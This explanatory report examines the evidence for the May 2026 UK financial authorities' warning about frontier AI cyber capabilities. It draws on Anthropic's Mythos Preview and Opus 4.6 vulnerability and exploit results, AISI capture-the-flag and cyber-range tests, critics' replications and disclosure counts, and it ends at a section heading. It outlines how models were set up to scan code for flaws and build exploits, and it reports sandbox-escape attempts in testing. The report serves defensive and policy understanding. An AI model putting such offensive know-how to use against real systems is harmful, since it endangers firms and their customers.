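# The AI cyber capability evidence behind the UK financial authorities' warning of May 2026

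## What the UK authorities said in May 2026

On 15 May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, told financial firms that the current generation of frontier AI models was "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve" in cyber security. In the same sentence they wrote that the models did this at "significantly higher speed, greater scale, and lower cost". Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The authorities made this claim near the top of a short joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience, most of which is advice to firms.

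The authorities named no model in the statement and gave no figures. The version on the FCA's website has an external link on the words "cyber capabilities", which may lead to evidence. A repost by the payments consultancy Neopay, *FCA, Bank of England and Treasury joint statement on frontier AI models*, preserves the link's label but not its address, and the link's destination could not be established. Anyone checking the sentence has to rely on what was public at the time and what the Bank said afterwards.

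### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence makes separate claims about skill, speed, scale and cost, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The claim about skill is the boldest of the four. Read literally, it means that models can now do things in cyber security that a skilled person could not do even with unlimited time. On a weaker reading, models do what a skilled person could do, only faster and for less money, and the claim about skill adds nothing to the other three. The wording favours the literal reading because it presents speed, scale and cost as additions to skill. The law firm Baker McKenzie summarised the authorities as saying that models may already exceed skilled humans "in terms of speed, scale, and cost". That summary presents as a possibility what the authorities stated as fact, and it omits skill as a separate claim.

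The authorities also did not explain who counts as a skilled practitioner. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, uses "practitioner" as a level of difficulty. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI's report on a model from the US company Anthropic, groups security exercises into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. The phrase in the joint statement may draw on that scale, but nothing in the statement connects the two.

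Speed is how long a model takes to do work that would take a person a day or a week. Scale is how much of that work can be done at once, since an operator can run many copies of a model but cannot copy an expert. Cost is the price per result, including the price of failed attempts. The authorities did not mention cost again, but they returned to speed and scale further down, where they wrote that frontier models can "rapidly identify and enable exploitation of a potentially large number of vulnerabilities" in firms' systems.

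The authorities' warning was about what models can do. They reported no attack on a bank or insurer in which a criminal had used such a model. They said the capabilities amplify threats to firms, customers, market integrity and financial stability "if used maliciously", and they expected those risks to increase as more advanced models became available.

### Addressees and status

According to *Busy Week for AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, the authorities directed the statement at all regulated firms and financial market infrastructures. These include banks, building societies and insurers, as well as the payment systems, clearing houses and securities depositories they use to settle with one another. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The FCA regulates how firms treat customers and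 behave in markets, and HM Treasury is the lead government department for the sector's resilience.

The authorities asked for action in five areas. They said boards should understand the risk and fund work to address it. Firms should find and fix more software flaws, and do so faster, track risks from suppliers and open-source software, limit what an attacker could access, and recover quickly from disruption.

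According to a footnote, the note making these requests "is not intended to introduce new expectations" and only brings together existing messages. The advice is based on operational resilience rules that firms already had to follow. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* defines operational resilience as the ability to prevent, respond to, recover from and learn from disruptions, whatever their cause.

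Lawyers accepted the footnote but still advised clients to take the statement seriously. Baker McKenzie saw the statement as a "clear supervisory signal" about how the FCA would apply its existing rules, and expected supervisors to judge firms' controls against a more demanding threat. Cooley treated it as a reminder of existing obligations that also showed where the authorities were heading. Andrew Bailey (2026), the Bank's governor, explained in a letter of 9 July to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee that firms have to plan for disruption that is "severe but plausible", and that frontier AI means more serious disruption now fits that description. A firm can therefore have more to do under a rule whose text has not changed. How much more depends on how accurate the statement's sentence about AI capability is.

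In November 2026, the PRA, the FCA and the Bank issued a set of practices on the shrinking time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that uses it, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). Like the May warning, the practices were non-binding.

### The terms and the institutions

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. If the software's developers do not know about it, it is called a zero-day vulnerability, because they have had zero days to repair it. A vulnerability does no harm by itself. To use it, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a working method or program that uses the flaw to do something unauthorised, such as reading another customer's records. Building an exploit can be much harder than finding the vulnerability.

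A patch, the developers' correction for a flaw, protects only the machines on which someone has installed it. Bailey warned that patching much faster and more often could itself cause errors and outages, even without an attack. A model that finds flaws quickly is therefore a burden to a bank as well as a help, whoever is running it.

Researchers measure AI models' cyber abilities mainly with two kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a test system and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", which proves that it got in. These tasks test particular skills in isolation. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model can attempt a whole attack, from reconnaissance to control of the network. AISI built one range, The Last Ones, to simulate a corporate network. Completing the attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours.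 A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. Neither range had active defenders.

Results also depend on the token budget, which is the limit on how many tokens a model may use in one attempt. Tokens are the small pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that models read and write. Whoever runs the model pays for each one, and the budget limits how much computation the model can use. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its easier capture-the-flag tasks, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on the ranges, where Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

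A report of what a model can do should therefore state the budget, which is also needed to judge the claim of lower cost. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) passed on Drew Breunig's argument that if a model keeps finding exploits for as long as someone pays for tokens, defenders have to spend more on discovering exploits than attackers will spend on using them.

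Three public or semi-public bodies connect these tests with the financial sector. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has tracked the cyber capabilities of AI since 2023. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said in an October written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the UK's technical authority on cyber security. AISI measures the models' capabilities, and the NCSC advises organisations on the implications. The joint statement refers firms to that advice. The Bank of England's copy, *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (2026), lists guidance on preparing for a "vulnerability patch wave", on why defenders need to be ready for frontier AI, and on what to ask before using AI models to look for vulnerabilities.

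The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) is a forum of financial firms and authorities, which the Bank co-chairs with the trade association UK Finance. It prepares the sector for shocks that no firm could handle alone. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) describes a CMORG exercise in which the sector rehearsed a total shutdown and restart after an infrastructure failure. Bailey wrote that in May 2026 CMORG brought firms, authorities, the NCSC and AISI together to discuss frontier AI, and then ran a webinar on the subject. The webinar took place on 14 May, so the people who had tested the models were talking with the financial sector in the two weeks before the statement.

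### From February to May 2026

The releases and publications that matter fall within about three months.

- February: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model on The Last Ones until Mythos Preview overtook it.
- 7 April: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It held the model back from general release and, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software.
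- By 14 April: AISI published its first Mythos results, which Willison discussed that day. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones from start to finish.
- April: OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The table of contents of the model's system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, lists a cyber evaluation by AISI among the outside tests. AISI's own account followed at the very end of the month; on the AISI blog it comes after a post of 28 April.
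- 13 May: AISI published a post on the trend, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, with results for GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The date comes from Kumail Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, a news report of Friday 15 May that places the post on the Wednesday.
- 14 May: CMORG held its webinar for firms.
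- 15 May: The Bank, the FCA and HM Treasury issued the joint statement.

The joint statement came 38 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and the evidence changed in that time. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a saved version of a model under development) completed both of AISI's ranges, while the version tested in April had completed one. AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability do not always need a new model release. The capabilities of the "current" models in the joint statement could therefore change even under a single product name.

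The post of 13 May also reported that models' cyber capabilities were improving faster than AISI had previously estimated. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. Neither the joint statement nor Bailey's letter shows whether the authorities had seen these latest results when they drafted their sentence, though CMORG gave them direct contact with AISI that month.

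### The models the Bank named

On the day of the warning, the link to particular models came from the press. MLex's *UK financial services firms warned of frontier AI cyber risks by govt* (2026), a regulatory news summary from the afternoon of 15 May, reported the warning alongside UK tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bank of England, FCA and Treasury Raise Alarm Over Frontier AI* repeated the warning's central sentence without addressing which models it described.

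The Bank named the models in July. In reply to questions from the Treasury Committee, Bailey wrote that Anthropic's Mythos "was the first to demonstrate this level of cyber capability" and that it was no longer the only such model, since GPT-5.5 had also shown a step change. A footnote cites AISI's April evaluation of GPT-5.5. Bailey added that the Bank and the PRA had concentrated on frontier AI and cyber risk since Mythos was released.

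Bailey sent the letter eight weeks after the statement, and he did not say outright that these were the models the authorities had meant in May. The letter is still the best public guide to their thinking. The authorities also used the word "step-change" for frontier models in the opening lines of the statement, and both models Bailey named were out by the time it was published.

Bailey singled out improvement in the length and complexity of the software tasks that models can complete, which is close to what AISI's trend post measures. A model that can write code, use tools, recover from its errors and keep going through a long sequence of steps is better placed to find a vulnerability and exploit it. Bailey was also more guarded than the joint statement, writing that success in a simulation does not alone show that a model could reliably attack a well-defended target, and that the models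 "can be costly to use at scale". The remark about cost seems to conflict with the "lower cost" in the May statement, but they could both be true if a model is cheaper than an expert for a single job but too expensive for a poorly funded attacker to run for months.

Bailey said the Bank could not publish information from its supervision of individual firms, which covered their preparedness, use of AI tools and resilience arrangements. That information would help the Bank judge how exposed banks and insurers are. It would be much less useful for judging whether a model can outperform a skilled practitioner, and the main evidence on that question is the public record of tests and disclosures. Bailey's letter also includes evidence that is more recent than the authorities' warning. Its figure of 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said it had found in open-source software with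 Mythos Preview, is a count as of 22 May, a week after the warning was published.

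## How AI models found and exploited software flaws

Much of that public record came from Anthropic. Between February and April 2026, its security researchers published counts of the flaws that Claude Opus 4.6, and then Claude Mythos Preview, had found in widely used software. They also tested how often each model could turn a flaw into a working exploit. Because the software was real, these results are stronger evidence than results from exercises. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in the results, and in April it could show outsiders very few of the flaws.

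### The search procedure

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described the method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, published on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. They placed the program under test and its source code in a container, a software environment cut off from the internet and other systems. They then ran Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model write and run programs, with a one-paragraph prompt that amounted to "please find a security vulnerability". The model read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to check them, repeating this as needed. It then either reported that it had found nothing or wrote a bug report with a demonstration and steps for reproducing the problem.

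Copies of a model given the same request tend to find the same flaws, so the researchers assigned each copy a different file. They first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and a file that processes data from the internet or checks users' identities would get a 5. Many copies worked in parallel, starting with the highest-rated files and working down.

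Another copy of the model then checked whether each reported bug was real and interesting. This removed reports that were technically correct but concerned situations hardly any user would meet. Security contractors checked the most severe of the remaining reports by hand, and Anthropic sent the ones they confirmed to the software's maintainers, who look after its code. Anthropic keeps the details private while the maintainers prepare a patch, for at most 90 days plus a further 45. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies these principles to open-source software, and to closed-source software that the company has permission to examine.

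The researchers looked mainly for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access. Operating systems and browsers are prone to these errors, and a standard tool called AddressSanitizer detects them while the program runs, so researchers cannot easily mistake a flaw the model imagined for a real one. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, call such a tool a task verifier and found that Claude works best when it has one. The focus on memory errors also limits what the results can show. A mistake in the rules about who may approve a payment, for example, causes no crash for a tool to detect, so a model looking for one would have less help.

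### Undiscovered flaws as a test

By late 2025 an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, had solved nearly every task in CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce vulnerabilities that people have already found. Ben Asher and colleagues built a harder set from past Firefox flaws, and Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of those as well. The researchers could not tell how far to trust the result, because the model's training data might have included descriptions of the same flaws. Their concern was reasonable, since Mythos Preview referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases when Carlini and colleagues asked it to exploit known Linux flaws.

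Finding a zero-day vulnerability is better evidence of a model's ability than reproducing a known one, because the model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has reported. The search is also useful because maintainers can fix the flaws it finds.

A count of discovered flaws cannot give a success rate, because nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains. Anthropic also had no group of human experts search the same code with the same time and money, a comparison needed to support the authorities' use of the word "exceeding". Anthropic instead pointed to the age of the flaws, some of which had survived decades of review. Their age is suggestive, but a flaw can also last for decades because few people ever looked closely at that part of the code.

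### Opus 4.6: many flaws, few exploits

The first large count of flaws found by a model appeared on 5 February 2026. Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). SC Media's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the model worked in a virtual machine with ordinary utilities and fuzzers, which are programs that feed software random input until something breaks. The researchers had not written a special harness, the software that directs a model and handles its results.

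Anthropic then turned to Firefox, a large and heavily tested browser. Opus 4.6 reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. While the researchers checked and submitted that flaw, the model produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Over two weeks it found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated 14 of them high-severity, a number equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities fixed in 2025.

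Ben Asher and colleagues scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports, which yielded 22 recognised vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues later wrote that all 112 were true positives. Given that only 22 were recognised as vulnerabilities, "true positive" here must mean a real bug, whether or not it matters for security. The same ambiguity affects the argument over Anthropic's later and much larger counts.

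Opus 4.6 did far worse at exploiting flaws. The researchers gave it the flaws it had found and asked it several hundred times to write working exploits, at a cost of about $4,000. It succeeded twice, and both exploits worked only in a test environment without some of a modern browser's protections. On 6 March Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that the model was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which favoured defenders. They doubted that the gap would last long.

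### Mythos Preview: the exploit results

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a month later. The researchers had by then turned the Firefox exploit test into a benchmark, and the new model produced 181 working exploits on it, compared with two from the older model. Mythos Preview gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

Anthropic described the test in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. The model received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered in Firefox 147 and made five attempts from each, 250 in total. To succeed, it had to copy a secret from one directory to another, which a web page's code should never be able to do. *Firefox 147*, an unofficial transcription of the system card's charts, gives a full success rate of 72.4% for Mythos Preview, which matches 181 successes in 250 attempts, and 0.8% for Opus 4.6, which matches two.

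The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, almost all of which relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview picked these out as the most promising wherever it started. When Anthropic reran the test without them, Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models. Overall, it used four distinct flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 used one, unreliably. The target was a partial copy of Firefox without the sandbox, which confines a web page's code, or the browser's other layers of defence. The benchmark is therefore good evidence of a jump in capability between models, but poor evidence of how often Mythos Preview could break into the version of Firefox that people use.

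Anthropic also regularly runs a broader test of its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that continuously tests open-source software. Anthropic grades the worst crash the models can cause on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of what the program does next). Each model had one run at each of the projects' roughly 7,000 entry points.

| Result on about 7,000 entry points | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
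|---|---|---|
| Crashes at levels 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Crashes at levels 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Full control (level 5) | 0 | 10 |

The ten targets were fully patched, so installing the latest updates would not have protected their users. The success rate was still low, at ten in 7,000 runs, or about one in 700. A single run against one particular program would usually fail, but someone who can pay for thousands of runs and is willing to break into any program is much more likely to succeed. The result is therefore more relevant to the authorities' claim about scale than to their claim about skill.

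Carlini and colleagues also described individual cases. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, and without human help wrote an exploit that gave an attacker with no account on the machine complete control of it. It also combined four flaws to escape the sandboxes of a browser, which the researchers did not name. It found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not produce a working exploit. In FFmpeg, a video library, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Carlini and colleagues thought that flaw would be hard to exploit.

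Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work. Carlini and colleagues attributed the results to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which other developers were pursuing too.

### The cost of a search

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in firewalls and other internet equipment. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50.

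The $50 price covers only the run that found the flaw. The researchers ran the search a thousand times, at a total cost of under $20,000, and could not have known in advance which run would succeed. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight".

The $20,000 spent on the thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost was a few hundred dollars per finding. But the OpenBSD crash was the most serious, and someone who wanted a flaw at least that bad would have had to pay for most or all of the search. The $20,000 also excludes the cost of the hours people spent checking the reports.

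Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview build Linux exploits from flaws that were already public, giving it little more than a catalogue number and a reference to the corrected code. One of the harder exploits took under a day and cost under $2,000. They estimated that a skilled researcher has historically needed days to weeks for each such flaw. This is some of the most direct support in the April publications for the words "higher speed" and "lower cost" in the joint statement, although the figure for human researchers is an estimate from experience, not a measurement.

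### Project Glasswing and the "thousands" of flaws

Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a programme for using it to find flaws in important software and report them to the people who could fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days.

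The announcement also contains the sentence closest to the one the UK authorities published five weeks later. According to Anthropic, AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". This claim is narrower than the joint statement, which covered cyber capabilities in general, but bolder, because it places the models above nearly everyone in the field. Anthropic offered the discoveries as support but gave no measured ranking of people against models.

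Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had found "thousands" of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched on 7 April. The company withheld the details of these because publishing them would have helped attackers, so outsiders had to judge the total from a sample.

Contractors reviewed 198 of the reports by hand. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them and came within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if the remaining reports were as accurate, Anthropic had found more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

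That assumption may not hold. Anthropic sent its most severe findings to the contractors, so the 198 were probably not a random sample of everything the model had produced. Anthropic was also paying the reviewers, and the maintainers, who know their own software best, had not yet given their view of most of the flaws. The claim may still be true, but anyone relying on the word "thousands" in April was relying on a projection by the company that had made the model.

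As a safeguard, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for the flaws it mentioned but could not describe. These are short codes computed from the withheld documents. Once a document is published, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that Anthropic had that exact document in April. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledged, nobody can use the hash to verify what the document contains.

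### Mozilla's 271 flaws

The best outside support before the joint statement came from Mozilla. On 21 April it announced that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla had worked closely with Anthropic, so it was not a neutral judge. But it had little to gain from fixing flaws that weren't real, and it had to read the reports, decide which were valid and ship the fixes to users.

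Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), published about two weeks later, lists 180 of the flaws as high-severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla also published a dozen of the bug reports months earlier than it normally would, so that others could judge their quality.

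Mozilla attributed the increase from the 22 flaws found with Opus 4.6 to the 271 found with Mythos Preview both to much more capable models and to its own engineers becoming much better at using them. Using Opus 4.6, the engineers built and tuned a harness that made the model write and run a test for each suspected flaw, along with a process for removing duplicates, assigning bugs and releasing fixes. They switched to Mythos Preview when they got access. In their experience, the better model improved every step, but the figures do not separate its contribution from that of the engineers' work.

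Mozilla rates bugs by the type of crash they cause, so a high severity rating also does not mean that an attacker could have broken into Firefox. Mozilla assumes that any of the serious types could be exploitable with enough effort, and generally does not build exploits to find out. A single high-severity bug is usually not enough to compromise the browser, because an attacker has to get through several layers of defence. The logs contained evidence that those layers work. Mozilla's engineers found that the model had tried many times to escape the sandbox by a route that had worked for human researchers in recent years, and that every attempt failed because Mozilla had since changed the browser's design.

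In *The zero-days are numbered*, its announcement of 21 April, Mozilla judged Mythos Preview "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers, whose work it has spent years studying. Mozilla had also seen no bug that an elite human could not have found. By that account, the model could find the same kinds of flaws as the best people, but it found more of them and found them faster.

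### What critics said before the joint statement

Some critics argued that Mythos Preview was less special than Anthropic had suggested. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort gave small, cheap models the pieces of code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Most of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Fort had a commercial interest, because he works at AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities. All eight models spotted the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest cost $0.11 per million tokens, whereas Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written once the free credits ran out.

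The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One of the eight models identified the whole problem, and another rated the code as robust. Fort concluded that ability in this field is "jagged", with no model best at everything. He also concluded that the system built around a model matters more than the model itself.

Within two days, a reader pointed out a large gap in the experiment. One of the small models reported a vulnerability in the FreeBSD code even after the flaw had been fixed. Fort then ran six models three times each on both the vulnerable and the corrected code. All six found the flaw in the vulnerable code on every run, but only one recognised on every run that the corrected code no longer had it. Three reported a vulnerability in the corrected code every time. A model that reports a vulnerability in both versions has not shown that it can find flaws. Fort published these results and argued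 that they show why a good system around the model is essential.

Fort had also done part of the models' work by choosing the code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the small models received very detailed context, including which parts of the code to examine. In a real search, finding the right function in a huge codebase is a large part of the task. Fort acknowledged that his tests did not show small models discovering and exploiting a flaw from start to finish. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covered his study and a similar one under a headline that went well beyond what he had claimed. Fort's separate post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, offered evidence of a full search. It reported that AISLE's own system had found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished with it.

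Fort's criticism weakens Anthropic's claim to have a unique model more than it weakens the authorities' sentence, which refers to frontier models in the plural. If cheaper models in a good system can find many of the same flaws, the capability is more widespread than Anthropic implied. Fort largely agreed with Anthropic about exploits, and wrote that a model like Mythos Preview stood out from others in that area.

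The other notable critic, Daniel Stenberg, based his assessment on the results of a Mythos scan. Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data transfer tool with more than twenty billion installations. On 11 May, four days before the joint statement, he published *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), about a scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code run by someone with access to the model. The scan report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of checking, curl's security team judged three to be false alarms, one to be an ordinary bug and one to be a real vulnerability of low severity.

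Stenberg called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it was noticeably better at finding flaws than earlier AI tools. Those tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and he accepted that they had found the easier bugs. This made curl a hard test for the model, and the result is a poor guide to what it would find in software that nobody has examined with AI. Stenberg noted that curl is only one project. He also stressed that AI tools in general are much better at finding security flaws than anything before them, and that anyone with time and some curiosity can now use them to do so.

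By 15 May, the critics had given good reasons to doubt Anthropic's severity ratings and its claimed lead over other models in finding flaws, but little reason to doubt its exploit results.

### Later evidence: exploits

Everything from here on appeared after the joint statement, and the authorities cannot have relied on it in published form.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 22 May 2026) reported results from two new academic benchmarks. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of them. No other model achieved it on any of the 41 in the standard set-up, though one did on two of them with a proprietary harness. The test kept V8's own sandbox on, which answers part of the objection to the Firefox benchmark.

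ExploitGym is larger, with 898 patched vulnerabilities, and allows up to two hours for each attempt. With most security protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, but the academics checked the full transcripts for ExploitBench. The flaws were already public, so the models may have memorised them, but that would not easily explain a tenfold difference between two models from the same company. These results made it much harder to dismiss the jump in exploitation as a product of Anthropic's own tests.

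### Later evidence: the disclosure record

Also on 22 May, Anthropic published an update, again titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), which reported 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities from scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Andrew Bailey later cited this figure to Parliament. The model had rated 6,202 of the candidates as high or critical severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were of high or critical severity.

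This was a much better check on the April claim than the 198 reports had been. The claim held up well on the number of real flaws, but less well on severity. Only 62.4% of the model's high and critical ratings were confirmed, far fewer than the 89% exact agreement in April had suggested. Anthropic projected from the new rate that it had found nearly 3,900 severe flaws in open-source software. "Thousands" was therefore still a fair word, but it still described a projection, with just over a thousand confirmed. Anthropic also said its partners had found more than ten thousand other high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, but outsiders had no comparable breakdown of those.

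Fixing confirmed flaws went slowly. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) posted the first counts from a new public web page to an open-source security mailing list. The latest counts on that page (Anthropic, 2026) run to 2 November and include findings by other Claude models.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
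| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the May figures. He found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a patch and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while refusing to release details. Anthropic had explained that the 90-day window had barely begun, that it was probably missing some patches issued without an advisory, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to send reports more slowly. The first reason became weaker as the months passed, but maintainers are still overloaded, so the number of patches depends as much on how many people are available to write them as on what the models can find.

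Other complaints were about the records themselves. In June the security company VulnCheck noted that Anthropic's April research had identified only one Mythos vulnerability by its public catalogue number, and that Anthropic's ledger of disclosed flaws had stayed at 27 fixed entries for nearly three weeks. Around the start of September, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity reviewed a fuller version of the ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). He counted 202 fixed findings, while Anthropic's headline total was 421. In 18 cases the maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic told them about it.

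Garrity's most useful comparison was between Claude's severity ratings and the maintainers'. Among findings with both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. That gap is wider than the one the security firms had found, and Anthropic was not paying the maintainers. Garrity also doubted Anthropic's true positive rate because the ledger had more withdrawn entries than fixed ones. This argument is weaker because, according to the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company also withdraws an entry when an edit to its text gives it a new hash. A withdrawal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the flaw was not real.

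By 2 November outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009 of those (94.2%) as valid. Anthropic counts a candidate as valid if the bug is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers do not intend to fix it. The unreviewed candidates are less certain, since a candidate can be any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a model has produced. Of the 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers, 3,225 had gone to them without an outside firm's review and may include false alarms. In the same update Anthropic lowered some of its earlier totals after discovering that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of one another.

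The flaws with published details are mostly memory errors, as expected from the search method. Some exceptions matter to any business with a login page, including a complete bypass of the login system in the messaging platform Rocket.Chat. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, and built an exploit that could have made a fake bank website look genuine. wolfSSL's maintainers have fixed the flaw. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure than its true positive rate. About one in eight of the flaws it had reported by November had a fix.

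## Tests of single skills and the length of task a model can finish

Unlike Anthropic's counts of flaws, capture-the-flag tasks can show how often a model fails, because each task has a known solution and testers can repeat the attempt. By 15 May 2026, AISI had published two findings relevant to the joint statement: how often Mythos Preview succeeds at the hardest tasks, and how fast the length of task that models can finish has been growing.

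### AISI's capture-the-flag suite

AISI's four difficulty levels reflect the experience a person would need to solve the tasks. The clearest public definitions are in a footnote in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, two months after the joint statement. The definitions cover 70 of the 96 tasks then in the suite.

| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
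|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cyber security | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cyber security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The boundaries between levels are rough. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* equated the apprentice level with less than one year of experience, while the later footnote gives one to three years.

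The tasks involve finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). AISI keeps the tasks private, so models are less likely to have memorised the solutions than in Anthropic's tests on known Firefox flaws. But this also means outsiders cannot judge whether the tasks labelled "expert" deserve that label.

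A model works on each task through a simple harness. When the record of its work grows too long for the model to read at once, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the model receives feedback on whether it has completed the task, but not on partial progress. An attempt ends when the model finds the flag or runs out of tokens.

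In April 2026, AISI gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each task, with the larger budget of 50 million tokens for the practitioner and expert levels. It succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. The best models of late 2023 succeeded in fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks, and AISI put the figure at about 50% by the end of 2025.

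The 73% is the share of attempts that succeeded, not the share of tasks the model could solve, because it may have solved some tasks every time and others only once or twice. AISI did not say how many expert-level tasks the score covers. If the April test used the same eight as the July subset, 29 of 40 attempts succeeded, and a single task solved every time instead of never would add 12.5 percentage points. The rise from zero to well over half in a year is far too large to be due to chance in a small sample, but a difference of a few points between two models could easily be.

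### What a larger token budget buys

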